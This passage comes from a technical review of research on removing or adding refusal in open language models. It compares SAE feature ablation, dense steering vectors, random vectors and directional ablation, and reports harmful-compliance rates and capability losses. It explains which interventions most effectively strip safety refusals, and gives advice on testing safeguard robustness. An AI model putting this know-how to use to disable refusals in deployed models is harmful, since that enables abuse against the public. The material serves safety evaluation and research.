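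A poor choice of dense edit seems a more likely explanation than Luo and colleagues' view that the result reflects how Llama represents refusal. Bodin and colleagues' best contrastive vector scored 0.96 for steerability on the same model. Even if it induced refusal perfectly, that score means it removed refusal on at least 92% of the harmful prompts that counted toward the score, at one strength or another. Yeo and colleagues also found directional ablation highly effective on this model. The prompts, vectors and scoring differ between these papers, but dense edits can clearly weaken this model's refusals. Luo and colleagues did not repeat their same-layer test on Llama. If they had, the result might have reversed, as it did on Gemma 2 9B.

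The SAE edit's lead was even larger on Gemma 2 27B. With the large set, it succeeded on 75.2% of prompts and kept 97.7% of answers coherent, with a perturbation size of 0.275. Even the weakest dense setting had a larger perturbation size, 0.603, yet it succeeded on only 43.3% of prompts and kept 87.9% of answers coherent. The next stronger dense setting left only 16% of answers coherent.

The two edits weren't compared at equal disturbance, because no dense setting came close to a perturbation size of 0.275. Even the weakest dense setting damaged the text while removing refusal on many prompts. A gentler one might have kept more answers coherent, but it's unknown how many refusals it would have removed. The dense edit again acted at every layer. The researchers also ran this model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which left the unedited model with only 12% on GSM8K and 59% on MMLU.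 They therefore make no claim about how either edit affects the 27B model's capability.

### Successes that disappear on Gemma 2 2B

The same SAE edit failed badly on the smallest model. By Llama Guard's labels, it still beat dense steering at every layer, by 6 to 17 points at equal perturbation size. But it scored 12 to 19 points lower on MMLU and 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K. The unedited model got 62% on GSM8K in Yeo and colleagues' tests, so the edit probably destroyed most of the model's ability to solve these problems.

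HarmBench's classifier then scored the same answers and counted most of the successes as failures. The table gives the percentage of successes after the coherence check, along with the judges' agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| Model and edit | Llama Guard | HarmBench | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, dense | 42.3 | 36.3 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE, small set | 30.2 | 12.1 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE, medium set | 35.4 | 6.3 | 0.10 |
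| Gemma 2 2B, SAE, large set | 47.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE, medium set | 31.0 | 29.1 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE, large set | 35.5 | 34.7 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE, very large set | 39.0 | 36.8 | 0.35 |

As the SAE edit to the 2B model grew, Llama Guard counted more answers as successes, while HarmBench's classifier counted fewer. With the large set, Llama Guard counted nearly half of the answers as successes and HarmBench's classifier counted fewer than 1%. Most of the answers Llama Guard counted apparently sounded unsafe but didn't carry out the request.

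The prompts may not explain the disagreement. HarmBench's classifier wasn't quite designed for user-written jailbreaks like these, but the Llama prompts came from the same collection, and the two judges' success rates nearly match there. Even on Llama, though, the judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, so the overall rates are more reliable than any single label.

The table already excludes answers that failed the automatic coherence check, so the check missed the problem on the 2B model. It tests for length, variety and repetition, and a fluent but off-topic answer can pass. The check works much better on obvious nonsense. Luo and colleagues read 30 answers from the very large SAE edit on Gemma 2 9B that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe and the check had rejected, and found all 30 degenerate. Of 30 answers from the large-set edit that had passed as unsafe and coherent, 25 were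 real harmful compliance. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a single annotator read the answers and was not blind to the edits.

Small model size alone can't explain why Luo and colleagues' edit failed. Yeo and colleagues' combined search got harmful compliance from the same 2B model with only a small loss on GSM8K. Their search by similarity alone failed, and Luo and colleagues also ranked features by similarity alone. Luo and colleagues' result therefore counts against that ranking method on a 2B model more than against SAE edits of small models in general. Their warning against assuming that results from small models hold for larger ones is still sensible.

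### Adding refusal instead of removing it

Luo and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse on Gemma 2 9B. They tried to make the model refuse harmful prompts that it usually answered, either by adding the refusal direction or by amplifying the SAE's refusal features. Without an edit, the model complied with 90.8% of these prompts.

At equal perturbation size, amplifying SAE features reduced harmful compliance more than dense steering did, but it also damaged reasoning far more. Reducing harmful compliance to 30% took a perturbation size of about 0.30 with dense steering, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3 points and MMLU by 1. The SAE edit took a perturbation size of about 0.24 but lowered GSM8K by 19 points and MMLU by 6. At 0.47, the largest size compared, GSM8K accuracy was 68% with dense steering and 4% with the SAE edit. O'Brien and colleagues also found heavy losses when they clamped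 a refusal feature upward.

From these results, Luo and colleagues conclude that SAE ablation is the more surgical way to remove a behaviour and dense steering is the better way to add one. Their evidence supports the claim about adding refusal, at least for this model. The claim about removal depends on comparisons with dense steering applied at every layer. In the one model where they applied dense steering at only one layer, it removed more refusal than SAE ablation at every perturbation size, and it reduced capability less at the largest size.

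### Where directional ablation fits in

None of these experiments tested full directional ablation, which deletes the refusal direction. The dense edits push activations by a chosen amount instead. This includes the restricted version that Luo and colleagues call "projected dense", in which they fitted the direction into the space covered by the SAE's features before steering along it.

Directional ablation has no strength setting, but one can still put it on the same scale. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length one, its perturbation size is:

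‖x' − x‖ / ‖x‖ = |x·r| / ‖x‖

Ablation moves an activation by a fraction of its length equal to the absolute cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction. An activation with a cosine similarity of 0.3 would move by 30% of its length, about as far as the largest dose moves activations in Gemma 2 9B. Nobody seems to have tested whether ablation, which moves activations more on some prompts than on others, produces more harmful compliance than a constant push with the same average disturbance.

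Yeo and colleagues compared directional ablation with SAE edits, but without matching the perturbation sizes. A small course project on a 500-million-parameter Qwen 1.5 model, which also didn't match them, compared ablation at every layer with adding the decoder vector of a feature active on harmful prompts. According to HarmBench's classifier, ablation produced nearly twice as many harmful answers as adding the vector. Combining the two edits produced more than either alone, but slightly worsened performance on ordinary prompts.

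That project involved hardly any tuning, and adding a decoder vector is itself a form of dense steering, so its results are weak evidence about removing features. The results also depended on the judge. A refusal direction rebuilt through the SAE seemed to work better than the ordinary one when scored by phrase matching, but not when scored by HarmBench's classifier, apparently because the SAE-based edits made the answers less coherent.

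### What a failed edit says about a model's safeguards

These reversals matter to anyone testing whether an open model's refusals survive tampering. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tester who tried only dense steering at every layer would have seen at most 5.7% harmful compliance and might have concluded that the model's refusals were robust, but SAE ablation reached 39%. On Gemma 2 9B, a tester who used only SAE ablation would have seen about 21%, while a plain vector at the same layer gave almost 50%.

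One failed edit is therefore poor evidence that a model's refusals are robust, because the test may have used the wrong layers, a poor vector or badly chosen features. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a useful test would try several kinds of edit, including directional ablation, over a range of strengths and report the most successful. It would also need more than one judge, since a tester who relied only on Llama Guard to judge Gemma 2 2B's answers would have mistaken broken answers for a serious breach.

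### AxBench and the wider dispute over SAE steering

Luo and colleagues' result on Gemma 2 9B resembles an earlier steering result from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector. The task is to make the model work a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to everyday instructions. The benchmark tests concepts in general, not the removal of refusal.

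A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it follows the instruction (I), includes the concept (C) and reads fluently (F). The benchmark combines these into a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/I + 1/C + 1/F)

In AxBench, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. An edit therefore gets no credit for producing nonsense that contains the concept, much as Luo and colleagues don't count an incoherent answer as a success. But AxBench picks a steering strength that gives a high score rather than comparing edits at equal disturbance.

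Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that SAEs performed poorly partly because of which features were chosen. Many features respond to a topic in the input but do little to produce it in the output. To find features that do affect the output, they amplify each feature once on a neutral prompt and measure how much this raises the probability of the words its decoder vector should promote. They call this increase the output score and discard features with low scores.

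The table gives some of Wu and colleagues' scores for Gemma 2 9B, followed by those of Arad and colleagues. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights, and ReFT-r1 trains an edit to the activations.

| Method | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
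| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin. Difference-of-means vectors, the kind researchers use for refusal, clearly outperformed SAE features at the earlier layer and barely outperformed them at the later one.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but that figure compares their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' scores. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than Wu and colleagues' did. Filtering raised the score over those unfiltered features by 86% at the earlier layer and 21% at the later one. The rest of the gain must come from other differences in how the two groups ran the test.

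In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen answered AxBench with what they call a "partial rebuttal". They relabelled features with tags from Stack Exchange and chose a separate strength for each feature, because they did not expect one value to suit them all. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had used a single value throughout. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each strength using part of the answers and scored it on the rest, so that tuning and testing on the same answers would not inflate a feature's score.

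With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score, and matched it for topics from several of the forums. It still scored below prompting, which had also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler. On the concept rating alone, which ignores fluency and instruction-following, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. So the features brought their topics into the text, and much of the remaining gap in overall score came from harm to the rest of the answer.

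Their method also makes the task easier for the SAE. They tested only the best matches between features and labels, so the SAE largely determined which topics they tested. Someone who wants to weaken refusal has to start with a fixed behaviour, and the dictionary may not contain good features for it.

One of AxBench's creators replied informally in *Methodological disaster zone*, annotations to a humorous song about the dispute. They restate that no method acting on a model's internals beats prompting at the basic version of the task. They also object that SAEs are supposed to discover features without supervision but often involve some, for instance through curated training data. The annotations put the computing cost of training Gemma Scope at more than $200,000. A mean-difference vector needs only a few hundred labelled examples, so an SAE method that also needs labelled data loses part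 of its main advantage.

Prompting's lead in AxBench doesn't carry over to refusal, because models are trained to follow an instruction to mention baseball but to refuse harmful instructions. AxBench also doesn't suit SAE ablation, since removing features cannot directly add a missing concept. AxBench ranks the mean-difference vector above SAE features, which is more relevant to refusal and agrees with the same-layer result on Gemma 2 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that better-chosen features and strengths could narrow the gap between them, but they have not tested this on refusal.

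## Why can steering for an unrelated purpose weaken refusal?

AxBench tests steering towards harmless topics such as baseball. A developer might use the same technique to give a chatbot a certain tone or format, without meaning to affect its safeguards. Several groups have found that such steering can still make a model comply with harmful requests, and that even steering in a random direction sometimes does. A drop in refusals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an edit changed something specific to refusal.

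### Random vectors and ordinary features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 random directions and added each one to the residual stream at a single layer, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 families on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. A language model judged the answers, with instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. Human annotators checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and disagreed with 6 of those judgments.

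Steering with random vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to an average of 1% to 13%, depending on the model, according to the abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the ICLR 2026 website. An earlier abstract gave 2% to 27%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a public SAE, adding each feature's decoder vector. The model complied with at least one of the 100 requests under 817 of the features, and with at least five under 353. The most harmful feature made it comply with 35. The worst features had innocuous labels, such as modal verbs and lists of options. Random vectors had a similar effect on the same model, with 387 of 1,000 producing compliance on at least five requests, though they were applied at a different layer and strength. At equal settings, SAE features raised compliance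 by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors, but that comparison used only one harmful request.

A vector that broke refusal on one request usually failed on others. Features that broke refusal in one category of harm were hardly more likely than average to break it in another. A company that offers steering to customers therefore can't screen out dangerous features by trying each on a few harmful prompts.

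These edits were large. The added vectors were half to twice as long as a typical activation, whereas many of the edits Luo and colleagues compared moved activations by 15% to 30% of their length. Stronger steering did not always increase harmful compliance, because beyond some point the text became incoherent.

Korznikov and colleagues found that the 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the refusal direction. At that similarity, even a vector twice as long as the activation would move it along the refusal direction by only about 5% of the activation's length, so these vectors do not seem to weaken refusal simply by pointing away from it. The researchers suggest that the vectors interfere with refusal in a more complicated, nonlinear way, but they infer this from ruling out the simple explanation and have not tested it directly.

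### Steering towards other traits

Vectors from contrastive activation addition differ because researchers build them from texts about a model's conduct, which may indirectly involve refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested such vectors on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They chose vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, and deliberately left out refusal itself. They used JailbreakBench again, and GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into safe, harmful and incomprehensible.

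In the most striking example, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak in the prompt. But most shifts without a jailbreak were below 15 percentage points, and some were decreases. Steering had a larger effect when combined with simple jailbreak templates, especially on the larger Qwen models.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy and openness generally increased compliance, as expected, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made the models refuse more, even though that trait sounds risky. Steering against LGBTQ rights also increased refusal, and sharply raised over-refusal in the Qwen models, while the self-awareness vector lowered it.

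A vector derived from unsafe training data on one subject can also make a model give harmful answers on others. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B to write insecure code and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts. Adding the average difference to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, made it give coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised harmful compliance. This is less surprising than a harmless feature weakening refusal, because the training data was itself unsafe, but most of the harmful requests were unrelated to that data.

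### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the effects of trait vectors. Suppose activations have two dimensions, where the first represents a trait and the second refusal. A harmful request has activation (1, 8). Adding the trait vector v = (3, −2) gives (4, 6), which strengthens the trait, as intended, but also lowers the refusal coordinate by 2. The cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction r = (0, 1) is about −0.55, and the minus sign means that v points partly away from refusal.

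The researchers computed this similarity for each of their vectors and compared it with how steeply harmful compliance rose as they went from subtracting the vector to adding it. They report the comparison for prompts with a jailbreak template, where the effects were clearest. In five of the six models, similarity accounted for most of the variation between vectors. Adding a vector that pointed against refusal increased harmful compliance, while adding one that pointed towards refusal reduced it. The sixth model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

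To test whether the overlap causes the damage, they removed it from each vector before steering:

v' = v − (v·r)r

This has the same form as directional ablation, but it changes the steering vector and leaves the model's own refusal component unchanged. In the toy example, v' is (3, 0), and the harmful request ends up at (4, 8) with its refusal coordinate intact. In real models, the change restored much less of the refusal. The table gives the average change in harmful compliance, up or down, across all traits and steering strengths, on prompts without a jailbreak.

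| Model | Original vectors, points | Overlap removed, points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.65 | 3.43 | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.54 | 1.16 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.20 | 3.53 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.87 | 2.36 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.33 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.21 | 1.80 | 19% |

Removing the overlap reduced the side effect in every model, so the overlap probably causes some of it, but at least three quarters of the side effect remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector with one direction removed can still affect the others, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. The overlap could also be partly a sign of other causes, since vectors that point against the refusal direction may tend to contain other components that encourage compliance. In that case, measuring the overlap would predict the side effect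 much better than removing the overlap would fix it.

Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts weakened refusal well for trait vectors but poorly for the SAE features in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Both findings could hold if steering can weaken refusal in more than one way. A moderately sized vector could weaken it by pushing against the refusal direction, while a very large vector pointing in any direction could disrupt the computation that produces refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this by steering the same model with trait vectors and SAE features of equal size.

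### Opening words and a smaller margin

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might use to make a model more useful. They built the first, which encourages compliance, from 100 harmless instructions, each with a refusing and a complying opening. The second makes a model answer in JSON, a common data format, and comes from comparing prompts with and without a request for JSON. To apply the JSON vector, they set each activation's component along its direction to the average for prompts that ask for JSON, much as the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues does with refusal.

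The researchers gave three models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, without jailbreaks, and scored the answers with the benchmark's classifier. Compliance steering raised harmful compliance in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, while refusals of harmless instructions fell only from 2% to 0%. This vector is designed to act on refusal, so some loss of safety was expected, but the loss was surprisingly large for such a small benefit. JSON steering, whose purpose is unrelated to refusal, raised the share of valid JSON answers in Llama 2 7B from 61% to 74%, but it also raised harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%.

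Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the first few words of an answer. One can split the probability of a whole answer into two factors:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Earlier work suggests that safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. Once a model has begun with "Sure" or an opening bracket instead of "I'm sorry", it tends to continue that way. To see whether steering also acts mainly on the opening, the researchers took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured how much steering changed the predictions at each token. The change was largest in the first few tokens and then dropped quickly. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the changed opening causes the rest of the harmful answer. A stronger test would steer only the first few tokens, or only the later ones.

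They also argue that steering reduces the model's internal safety margin. Suppose the model refuses whenever a harmfulness score w·x exceeds a threshold. Adding αv to x changes the score by α(w·v), whatever the request. With a threshold of 5 and a shift of −3, the model still refuses a plainly harmful request whose score falls from 9 to 6, but it answers a disguised version whose score falls from 7 to 4. Steering can therefore look harmless on plain requests and still make jailbreaks much more effective, as both groups report.

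The shift α(w·v) is negative when v points against w, so this account largely agrees with the one about overlap. The overlap determines which way the score moves, while the margin determines whether that movement changes the model's behaviour. The direct evidence for a smaller margin is fairly weak. Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE to map activations in two dimensions and found that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, but t-SNE distorts distances. The share was also nearly the same for both vectors (60.8% and 58.2%), although compliance steering did the most damage.

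### Separating the damage from the intended effect

If one part of a steering vector weakens refusal, it should be possible to remove that part and keep the rest. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a direction to remove instead of using the refusal direction. They choose it so that removing it from the vector restores as much refusal of harmful prompts as possible, while the vector keeps nearly all of its original effect on the target trait and over-refusal does not increase. Whenever training violates one of these two constraints, that constraint gets more weight in the next steps.

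They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) on three models. The table gives the average change in harmful compliance on requests without a jailbreak, at the strongest positive steering they tried.

| Model | Original vector, points | Trained direction removed, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +5.2 | +0.8 |
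| Llama 3.1 8B | +24.4 | +2.9 |

The edited vectors had about 105% of the original effect on the traits in Qwen2.5 7B, 88% in the 14B model and 113% in Llama. They also prevented most or all of the added vulnerability to jailbreaks, including types of jailbreak not used in training. Removing the ordinary refusal direction helped much less. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors.

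The Qwen2.5 14B row suggests a smaller effect than the earlier jump from 4% to 42%. The average rise across three traits was 5.2 points. If self-awareness alone had caused that whole rise, it would have added about 16 points, not 38. The two experiments used different judges, which may explain some of the gap.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. Their method finds a safer vector, but this doesn't show that the original contained a distinct harmful part, because removing a component along a trained direction can also add something new. For example, removing the component of v = (1, 0) along the trained direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.64, −0.48), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. Training could therefore produce a vector that pushes towards refusal, and under jailbreaks the edited vectors often did make models safer than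 they were without steering. But a simple push towards refusal can't fully explain the results, because it would help only when the vectors were added or only when they were subtracted, and safety stayed close to normal or better in both cases.

The separation also depends on the constraints. Dropping both for the corrigibility vector in Llama raised over-refusal by 50 points and made the model refuse almost indiscriminately.

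### What a control has to match

When clamping an SAE feature makes a model answer harmful requests, the cause may be the size of the change to the model's activations rather than what the feature encodes. The result is good evidence of an effect specific to the feature if random vectors of the same size, added at the same layer and tokens, leave refusal intact, but very little evidence if they weaken refusal about as much. A second control should use unrelated SAE features, since these can weaken refusal at least as much as random vectors do.

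Comparing a feature with one random vector isn't enough, because some random vectors broke refusal on many requests and others on few. It is better to test many and count how often they match the feature's effect. The comparison must also account for how the feature was chosen. If only 3% of random vectors match its effect, that looks convincing for a feature chosen in advance. It is weaker evidence for a feature picked as the best of 50, because the best of 50 independent random vectors would match it about 78% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues screened 52 features before choosing one, although they were looking for an increase in refusal, which disruption may be less likely to cause.

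Random controls have done little in other experiments. Luo and colleagues got almost no successes on Gemma 2 9B from removing random features, and Raj's random vectors shifted the intended answers by close to zero on average. Vector size may explain part of the difference, since a vector as long as the activation is a much larger change than most steering experiments need. The type of edit matters too, because removing random features does little if most of them are inactive.

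The choice of measure can also hide or reveal an effect. Raj averaged changes in both directions, so if random vectors made an answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others, the changes would cancel out. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, the models began at 0% harmful compliance, so the rate could only rise. Random vectors could therefore have no average effect on a behaviour and still make a model comply with a few requests it would otherwise refuse. A random control can detect this only if it uses harmful requests that the model normally refuses and counts the answers that carry them out.

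## Is refusal one direction or many features?

Directional ablation deletes one direction, whereas the SAE edits that work best change many features at once. Researchers have proposed three accounts of refusal that could explain why both kinds of edit succeed. Arditi and colleagues propose that a single direction carries refusal. A second account is that a range of directions controls it, and a third is that many features each contribute a part, so the single direction only summarizes them.

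### A cone of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions instead of computing them by averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that deleting it make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. Their training loss has one term for refusing harmless prompts when the direction is added, one for answering harmful prompts when it is deleted, and one that penalises any change that deletion causes on harmless prompts.

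Deleting the trained direction removed refusal about as well as deleting the mean difference, and subtracting it worked better on average. Deleting the trained direction also did less damage to TruthfulQA scores, lowering them by an average of 3.1 points across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, compared with 5.6 points for the mean difference. So the mean difference is neither the only refusal direction nor the best one. But the two aren't fully independent, because the researchers used the mean difference to generate the answers they trained on.

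They then looked for cones of refusal directions. A cone here consists of all the vectors that one can build from a few basis vectors b at right angles to each other, using coefficients λ that are never negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

Every direction in the cone has to have both properties. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The cone excludes negative coefficients because they would let one basis vector counteract another. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with several dimensions, which contain infinitely many refusal directions.

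Orthogonal directions in such a cone can each control refusal even if the model's decision depends on a single number. Suppose later layers trigger refusal whenever the sum of a prompt's coordinates along two orthogonal directions exceeds 6. The model refuses a harmful prompt at (4, 4), but setting either coordinate to zero lowers the sum to 4, and the model answers. Adding 5 to either coordinate of a harmless prompt at (1, 1) raises the sum to 7, and the model refuses.

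Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because deleting one in an early layer can change what later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected throughout the network. They found several refusal directions that meet it. This is good evidence that refusal has several separate inputs, but weaker evidence that it involves several separate decisions, since the two coordinates in the toy example would also meet the criterion.

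### Eleven kinds of refusal

If one direction carried all refusal, prompts refused for different reasons should give roughly the same vector. Joad and colleagues tested this with 11 groups of prompts from four public datasets. Six groups concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two contain requests the model cannot fulfil, including some that assume it has a body, and two contain questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last contains harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses. For each group, the researchers computed a mean-difference vector from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 it should answer.

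In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly orthogonal. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities and information. But the prompt groups also differ in topic and wording, and a difference in means reflects those differences too. Low similarity alone therefore doesn't show that the model refuses these prompts in different ways.

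Joad and colleagues next added each direction while Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B model answered 200 test prompts. They chose the prompts so that each unedited model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Ten of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 85% in all three models. The direction for incomplete requests did the same in Gemma but had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

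Rates this close to 100% are of little use for comparing directions, because any strong enough push towards refusal would produce such rates. In the more informative tests at lower strengths, over-refusal rose with refusal in much the same way for every direction, although the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. None of the directions increased justified refusals without also increasing unjustified ones.

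The directions did change how the models refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to reminders that it is not, and the direction from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion. Directions from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality. WildGuard, which was used to count refusals, can label all of these answers as refusals, so the uniform rates may partly reflect its failure to distinguish between them.

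Deleting directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, refusals of safety-related prompts fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in CoCoNot's non-safety groups. Refusal of those prompts therefore seems to depend on something the safety direction doesn't include.

In another test, the researchers pooled prompts that the unedited models had refused. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model stopped refusing after the researchers deleted a given direction.

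| Source of the deleted direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrongly refused harmless prompts | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 groups | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixed direction removed most refusals in every model, while most of the other directions removed few. Because the mixed direction is still a single direction, this result is as much evidence for a large shared component of refusal as for differences between kinds of refusal.

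The low figures for individual directions call for some caution. They are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the first test, unless the two tests used different prompts or different estimates of the safety direction. They also differ from other results with mean-difference vectors. For example, Cheng and colleagues bypassed refusal on 80% of harmful test prompts in the smaller Gemma 2 2B by subtracting such a vector.

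### How different directions can share one control

A shared component would explain why adding almost any of the directions works while deleting most of them doesn't. Suppose activations have four dimensions. The first represents refusal in general, and each of the others represents one reason for refusing. The directions for three kinds of refusal are:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)

d₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0)

d₃ = (1, 0, 0, 1)

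The cosine similarity between any two of the three vectors is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any one of them raises the first coordinate by the same amount. If later layers trigger refusal when that coordinate is high, all three vectors have the same effect on whether the model refuses, and the other coordinates affect only the content of its response.

Now take a harmful prompt of the second kind, with activation (5, 0, 5, 0). The table shows what remains after deleting different directions.

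| Direction deleted | Resulting activation | General refusal left |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (2.5, −2.5, 5, 0) | 2.5 |
| d₂ | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Average of all three | (0, −1.7, 3.3, −1.7) | 0 |

Deleting the direction for the wrong kind of refusal leaves half of the general component in place, which may be enough for the model to refuse, while deleting the average direction removes all of that component. The example is much simpler than a real model, but it reproduces the main pattern in the experiments.

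Joad and colleagues found a similar structure in Gemma and Llama using sparse autoencoders. They looked for features that were active more often on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. A small core of these features appeared in many of the 11 groups, and a longer tail appeared in only one or a few. The core features responded to harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation, while the tail features were linked to things like legal disclaimers or replies such as "I don't understand". Using only the highest-ranked features, they could rebuild each group's refusal direction with an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97.

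They also averaged the decoder vectors of the top features for each group and added the result. Refusal and over-refusal again rose together, and random features had much weaker effects. But the match with the original directions was imperfect. Adding the crime features made Llama refuse 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones, while the dense direction for the same group had brought both to 100%.

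It is also uncertain what the core features represent. A language model helped label them, and several shared features got labels about harm with one dataset and about missing abilities with another. These features may represent refusal in general, or they may combine several meanings that the SAE failed to separate.

### What happens after the vector enters

Cheng and colleagues found another reason why different vectors can have the same effect. They traced how a refusal vector changes a model's answer by treating the model as a network of connections between its attention and MLP parts. For each connection, they estimated how much the steered answer depends on the change the vector causes there. They then kept the most important connections and held all the others at their unsteered values. A subset containing 8% to 11% of the connections, called a circuit, was enough to recover 85% of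 the steering effect.

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of three steering vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, even though the vectors had low cosine similarities (0.10 to 0.42). One was a mean-difference vector, and the other two were trained on example answers with different objectives. The overlap measure counts a small circuit that lies entirely inside a larger one as a complete overlap.

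The vectors seem to act through the same parts of the model, and swapping their circuits provides stronger evidence of this. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

Much of that machinery is in the attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. A head computes a weight a_ij for how much token i takes from each earlier token j, then writes a transformed mixture of their activations h_j. Suppose a researcher adds the same vector s to the activation at every token. If W is the matrix for the head's transformation, and one ignores the rescaling that the model applies to activations first, the head writes:

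Σ_j a_ij W(h_j + s) = Σ_j a_ij W h_j + W s

The attention weights for each token add up to one, so the head writes Ws regardless of where it attends. Steering can therefore work without redirecting attention. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by blocking different parts of the effect in three models.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.8% |
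| All changes in the content heads carry | 64.0% |
| Only the direct contribution Ws | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the blocked effects overlap and interact. In some heads, the researchers could also link Ws to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for one vector that gave no recognisable words by itself.

This helps explain how many different directions can act as a single control on refusal, since vectors that look different can have the same effect once the same heads and MLPs have processed them. Extending this explanation to Joad and colleagues' 11 kinds of refusal is still an inference, because Cheng and colleagues' three vectors all targeted refusal of harmful requests and were all applied at the same layer. Vectors for refusing incomplete or impossible requests might act through other circuits.

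### The parts that build the direction

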